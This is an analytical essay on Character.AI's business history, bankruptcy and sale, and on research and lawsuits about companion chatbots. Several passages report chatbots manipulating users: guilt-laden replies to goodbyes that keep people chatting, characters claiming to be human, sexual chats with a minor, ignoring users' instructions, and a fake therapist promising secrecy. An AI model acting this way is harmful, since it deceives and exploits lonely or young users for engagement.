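Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas on 2 August 2024 and paid to license Character.AI's models. According to Contrary Research, Sundar Pichai had personally pleaded with them in 2021 to stay. About 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees joined them to work on Google's Gemini models, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Benzinga, citing the Financial Times, put the price at $2.7 billion. Investors were to receive $88 a share, about two and a half times the earlier price.

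Google hired Character.AI's founders without buying the company. Goldman (2024), in *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign*, called this the new blueprint for large technology companies, which were hiring the founders and some of the staff of well-known AI start-ups. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection, and Amazon with Adept.

Character.AI dropped the full-stack argument the same day. In a statement that Willison (2024) quoted, the company said that its goal of "personalized superintelligence" had initially required a full-stack approach, but that "many more pre-trained models are now available". It would use outside models more, alongside its own, and put the savings into post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into a usable product. CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* quoted another line of the statement, in which the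 company kept "the flexibility to use our own or externally available LLMs".

By October its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, was openly blaming the cost. "It got insanely expensive to train frontier models," he told the Financial Times, adding that even a very large start-up budget could hardly finance it. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* reported from the same interview that the company had largely given up competing with Google, OpenAI and Amazon on models. The August statement had mentioned only the availability of third-party models. Both reasons were probably real, since a free substitute makes an expensive project harder to justify.

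The change went further in 2025, when Perella's successor, Karandeep Anand, told WIRED that the company no longer pursued AGI, according to Futurism. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that by then it ran on open models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, and had 20 million monthly users in February. So the product kept a large audience without a frontier model of its own. That does not prove users did not care how intelligent the models were, because the open models had been getting smarter too.

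### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Colin Adams, by then the chief executive, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million and named high development costs as the cause.

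Adams gave the court detailed figures. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported on them for the news site 404 Media, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collected them. Dividing the totals for January to August 2026 by eight gives monthly averages that can stand next to the rest:

| Item | Amount per month |
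|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Compute, 2025 | $10 million |
| Compute, January to August 2026 | about $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue, best month | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |

In each of these years, the average compute bill was larger than the company's best monthly revenue. This supports Koebler's summary of the filings, which was that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Legal costs made things worse, but the published figures do not show by how much.

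Adams wrote that the company had cut its losses by moving to cheaper chips, adapting open models and reducing staff. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026. Compute spending had fallen by only about a quarter between 2024 and 2025, even though the company had stopped training frontier models in between. Most of the remaining spending probably went to answering users. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) pointed out that the computing cost of a companion app rises with every conversation, so popularity alone could not rescue it.

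Shazeer had told Wang that talking even to the biggest models should cost far less than the value of a person's time. The company's spending of $10 million a month supports this, since it comes to 50 cents for each of its 20 million users. But even in its best month, Character.AI brought in only about 27 cents per user on the same count, though the user figure may come from a different time. At $10 a month, $2.8 million in subscriptions means about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4 percent of users.

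Asked on No Priors about making money, Shazeer joked that the company would "lose money on every user and make it up in volume". He then said seriously that he would rather earn money by providing value to a huge number of people than burn investors' cash. Adams told the court that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability".

### The sale

Disney opened the sale with an offer of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology. A year earlier, Disney had sent the company a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters. The court approved the rules for the auction on 4 November, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

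The first bid for the app came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered in Delaware on 13 November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the company offered $10 million and that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. State attorneys general objected to the sale on privacy grounds.

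The auction, set for 1 December, more than tripled the price. The company announced the next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won the brand, apps and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney got its licence and some of the company's legal claims for the original $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gave only the cash part of the winning bid, as Faisal (2026) explained in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

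The two bids total about $52 million, or 5 percent of the company's 2023 valuation. About $45 million of that is cash, which is less than the reported debts. Both sales still needed the court's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete its purchase, the app goes to the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings.

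### Where the plan broke

Character.AI stopped following Shazeer's plan two years before it went bankrupt. It no longer trained frontier models or pursued AGI, so its collapse does not show whether selling AI friends would have led to general intelligence. It also does not show that building models in-house was a mistake, since the company was using other people's models when it failed.

Perella's 2024 explanation is more damaging to the plan. Shazeer had expected a hugely valuable application to attract the money needed to scale up. Character.AI had the audience he hoped for, with people spending hours a day on the site. It still could not finance the next generation of models, because people can value an AI friend highly and pay almost nothing for it.

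Conversational AI did attract enormous sums at other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, Koebler argued that OpenAI and Anthropic face many of the same costs but have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can subsidise AI with advertising. All four offer general assistants, which Shazeer expected to be boring, and have put great effort into coding, which he had passed over. He was right that talking to a computer could pay for scale, but AI friends seem to have been the wrong product for doing so.

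Shazeer continued to work on frontier models, first on Gemini at Google and then, from June 2026, at OpenAI. Neither company depends on revenue from AI friends to fund its models.

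## Hours of use, user choice and safety

Shazeer told No Priors in April 2023 that users who sent a message on a given day were active "for about two hours on average". The figure therefore excluded account holders who sent no message that day, and it gave heavy users far more weight than their share of all users.

Suppose a site has ten account holders. One chats for three and a half hours every day, and the other nine each chat for 20 minutes on one day in ten. On an average day, 1.9 of them are active and they spend a total of 228 minutes on the site, or two hours per active user. The average across all ten account holders is 23 minutes a day, though nine of them average two minutes.

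Three weeks before the podcast, Wang had given two hours a day as the average for "millions of users", without the qualification. Garcia repeated the figure to the Senate in 2025 as one for users in general. Both statements make ordinary use look heavier than it probably was. But heavy users matter most for questions of harm, and an average of two hours means that some people spent much longer.

Shazeer called the time users spent on Character.AI "a great metric that people are finding some sort of value", though he found it hard to say what that value was. His argument was reasonable, since people had plenty of other free entertainment and kept choosing it. But time spent does not show whether people were enjoying themselves or had trouble stopping, or whether the hours replaced television, sleep or seeing friends.

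In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not Character.AI co-founder Daniel De Freitas) and his colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps, including Character.AI. In roughly 40 percent of cases, the chatbot replied with a guilt appeal, a hint at something the user would miss, or a similar tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained this extra use, which Shazeer's metric would count as value.

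### Twenty million users, or millions

In the 20VC clip, the host mentions 20 million users and 450 million messages a day, but the clip's title has 20 million people "every day". Wang, on stage in the same weeks, spoke of "millions" of daily users. The host and Wang could both be right if the 20 million were people who used the site over a month or so.

The message count supports that reading. If 450 million messages a day had been divided among 20 million people, each would have had about 22, or one every five minutes over a two-hour visit, which is very slow for a chat. Three million daily users would have had 150 each, or one every 48 seconds, which is much closer to how people type.

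The company still had about 20 million monthly users in early 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026 and 21.6 million accounts in the United States alone. The number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of users, because some accounts are abandoned and some people have several.

### What is electricity for?

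When the No Priors hosts asked about his target user, Shazeer said the company would "just leave that up to the user". On 20VC he used an analogy, asking "What is electricity for?" and saying that individuals should decide whether it was for fun or productivity. In his view, the company's place was to provide useful tools and leave people in control.

Shazeer's evidence was that the company had not foreseen how people would use its characters. It had offered a psychologist character as an example, which got a little use, but many more users reported that a video game character had become their therapist. This is a good argument for a general tool, because if users find better uses than the designers do, restricting the product to the planned uses will destroy some of its value.

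Shazeer's argument for leaving users alone is weaker when applied to safety. He said in the same clip that the company was "totally not experts" in the mix of entertainment, companionship and emotional support that had emerged. He took this as a reason not to intervene, but it was equally a reason to hire experts.

The electricity comparison also leaves out safety rules, such as those on fuses and wiring, which apply whatever customers choose to plug in. Unlike electricity, a character replies to its users. The company trained the model that writes those replies, partly on what users liked, so the company influences what users go on to want.

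Shazeer made exceptions to the principle that users should decide what the product was for. He told No Priors that the company blocked pornography, which many users wanted, and that there had been "a bit of protest around that".

### Loneliness and practice

Shazeer thought it "just terrific" that lonely or troubled users turned to characters for emotional support. His figure of "billions of lonely people" was probably too high, but the unmet need is still enormous. The World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that loneliness affects about one person in six, or some 1.4 billion people.

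Shazeer also responded to the worry that chatbots would replace friends. On 20VC he said that social anxiety is one big reason people lack friends, and that socially anxious people could practise on a character. He again thought it was up to users whether they then talked more to humans or got into the habit of talking to machines.

The best evidence for the first claim comes from another paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot for about 15 minutes. This helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. In another experiment, participants talked to a chatbot daily for a week and felt less lonely after the sessions throughout the week. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. These experiments show relief over minutes and days, but they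 are weak evidence about the effects of a year of heavy use.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or in one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. In every condition, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end.

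That last result is a correlation. The researchers assigned the type of conversation but not the amount, so people who were already lonely may have talked more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, far less than the two hours that Shazeer reported.

For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated their chats, totaling more than 400,000 messages. About 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but about half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or partner when answering in their own words. This fits Shazeer's remark that the uses blur together, and it means that "just entertainment" was a poor description of the product. People with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship on the site, and users who sought it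 had lower well-being, particularly if they used the site heavily, confided a lot and had little human support. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it cannot show whether the lower well-being came before or after the use of chatbots for companionship.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested cause and effect in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user in randomised trials with 3,532 people. Participants liked the relationship-seeking versions at first, but over a month the appeal faded while signs of attachment grew. A month of use brought no detectable improvement in psychological or social health. People wanted more of these conversations even as they enjoyed them less, which is hard to reconcile with treating hours of use as a measure of value.

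A 2026 experiment by Li, Dunn and colleagues compared a chatbot with human contact, the alternative that Shazeer's critics have in mind. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?*, about 300 first-year university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot or writing a short journal. Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison is a little unfair to the chatbot because lonely people do not always have a willing stranger to text.

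Evidence on Shazeer's practice claim is more limited and somewhat more favorable to him. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, another companion app. About 23 percent said it stimulated their human relationships, 8 percent said it displaced them, and 3 percent credited it with stopping suicidal thoughts. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025. Of those who had used AI companions, 39 percent said they had applied skills from those conversations in real life. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither followed socially anxious people from a chatbot into a real conversation, as a test of his claim would require.

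A companion chatbot probably makes many people feel better for a while, but the longer studies have not found that it makes them less lonely. The heaviest users, who contributed most to Shazeer's average, seem to be the worst off.

### The safeguards he named

Shazeer described the site's safeguards to No Priors as a notice that everything characters say is made up and filters for pornography, self-harm and violence, but he did not mention age.

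A notice can correct the false belief that a character is human, but people can respond socially to a machine even when they know what it is. Shazeer and his co-founder had co-written a Google paper on LaMDA, which says that people extend social expectations to humanlike systems "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". Garcia's lawyers quote the passage in Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). They also allege that many characters, when asked, insisted that they were real people, which would contradict the notice printed above them.

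The filters also let harmful content through. In 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had adults pose as children on the site for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. An ordinary child would probably have encountered fewer, since the testers were looking for them, but the count is far too high for a working filter.

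### The joke about a pause

The open letter that Shazeer mocked in his joke to Wang came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. It called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted laboratories to use that time to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused, but no leading laboratory stopped training.

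In Shazeer's version, the pause was only a wait for more chips, which reversed its purpose. His answer in the a16z talk consisted of this joke and a brief remark about potential benefits. He did not argue that the danger was small or that he had a plan for it. On 20VC he again answered a question about fears by talking about opportunities, saying he wished people understood that the best applications had not been invented yet.

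Shazeer made the joke at an investor's event, so it is poor evidence of what he believes. It does show that he felt no need to give an argument, even though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, Garcia's son, began using the site in April 2023, just after his fourteenth birthday, and died the following February. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project make the following allegations on her behalf, which no court has found to be true. Within two months of starting to use the site, Sewell had become withdrawn and had quit his school basketball team. Characters held sexual conversations with him although he had mentioned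 his age, and one kept returning to the subject of suicide after he wrote about it. The company rated the app 12 and over in Apple's store until around July 2024, when it raised the rating to 17.

His parents knew that something was wrong and found him a therapist, who saw him five times. According to the complaint, the therapist did not know about Character.AI either and suggested that he use social media less.

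Garcia's lawyers also tested how far users controlled the characters. They say that when a user told a character not to behave sexually, it did so anyway. If that is right, "users decide" was partly untrue even for adults.

The complaint makes mistakes when it quotes Shazeer's interviews. It presents his remark about wanting to "maximally accelerate" as something he said before leaving Google, but he said it on stage with Wang two years after he left. It also cites the a16z video for a passage from 20VC in which he called Character.AI "a product first company". The lawyers used that passage to argue that the app was a product. This mattered because American law holds makers strictly liable for defective products, so a plaintiff need not prove carelessness. In her later testimony, Garcia also quoted the January 2023 Good Time Show, where by her account he wanted to "let people use it however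 they want".

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters say. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept at that stage that the output was speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including product liability, but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* stresses that she kept the founders as defendants. Shazeer continued to dispute the Florida court's jurisdiction over him. According to Fortune, Google had denied any part in developing Character.AI's products.

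Judges ruling on such a motion assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask whether they would support a legal claim. The judge therefore made no finding about what happened to Sewell. The decision still worried defenders of free speech. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported it with a brief arguing that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. CDT and EFF, two digital rights groups, also backed an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

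No higher court decided the question in this case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case along with several others, which Harrison Dupré describes as lawsuits accusing the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. The terms are not public, and no jury heard the evidence.

### The states

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed the same month, names the company and both founders as defendants, including Shazeer personally. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to Character Technologies and other AI companies demanding protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the states did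 not see the problem as limited to companion apps.

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, the dispute over its users' conversations shifted to who would own them. Two days later, 40 attorneys general notified the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), the attorneys general described a test in which a character posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me".

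In November attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that they put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The data included chats about self-harm and eating disorders, IP addresses, and risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged. The attorneys general said the contract would not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour deletion requests.

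The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer would run the platform and was not a data broker. It said that adults' chats would move with their accounts so that adults could keep using them, and that no accounts or data of under-18 users would transfer. This meets the states' most serious objection only for minors whom the company has identified, because a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 has an adult account, and the chats in it would transfer.

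The sale also includes the models. Shazeer had told Wang that the company pulled in "lots of user data as feedback". Leaving children's accounts out of the sale does not remove whatever the models learned from their conversations. Jones argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models.

### Children as users

Shazeer's principle depends on users knowing what is good for them, or at least noticing when something is bad and stopping. That is reasonable to expect of most adults but not of a lonely 14-year-old. Under a similar distinction in law, minors can back out of most contracts, and Garcia's lawyers relied on this rule to reject any agreement Sewell had made with the company.

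Parents could decide instead, but only if they know what their child is using. Garcia says neither she nor the therapist knew. The company added some parental tools in 2025, after her lawsuit.

That autumn the company abandoned the principle for minors. It first limited them to two hours a day, the figure Shazeer had offered as a sign of value, and then ended their open-ended chats in November. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

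The ban took the practice away from teenagers who found it useful, and some will have moved to apps with fewer restrictions. Enforcing it requires checking ages, so adults also have to give up some privacy. A version that was safe for teenagers would have been better than a ban, but the company had not managed to build one after three years of trying.
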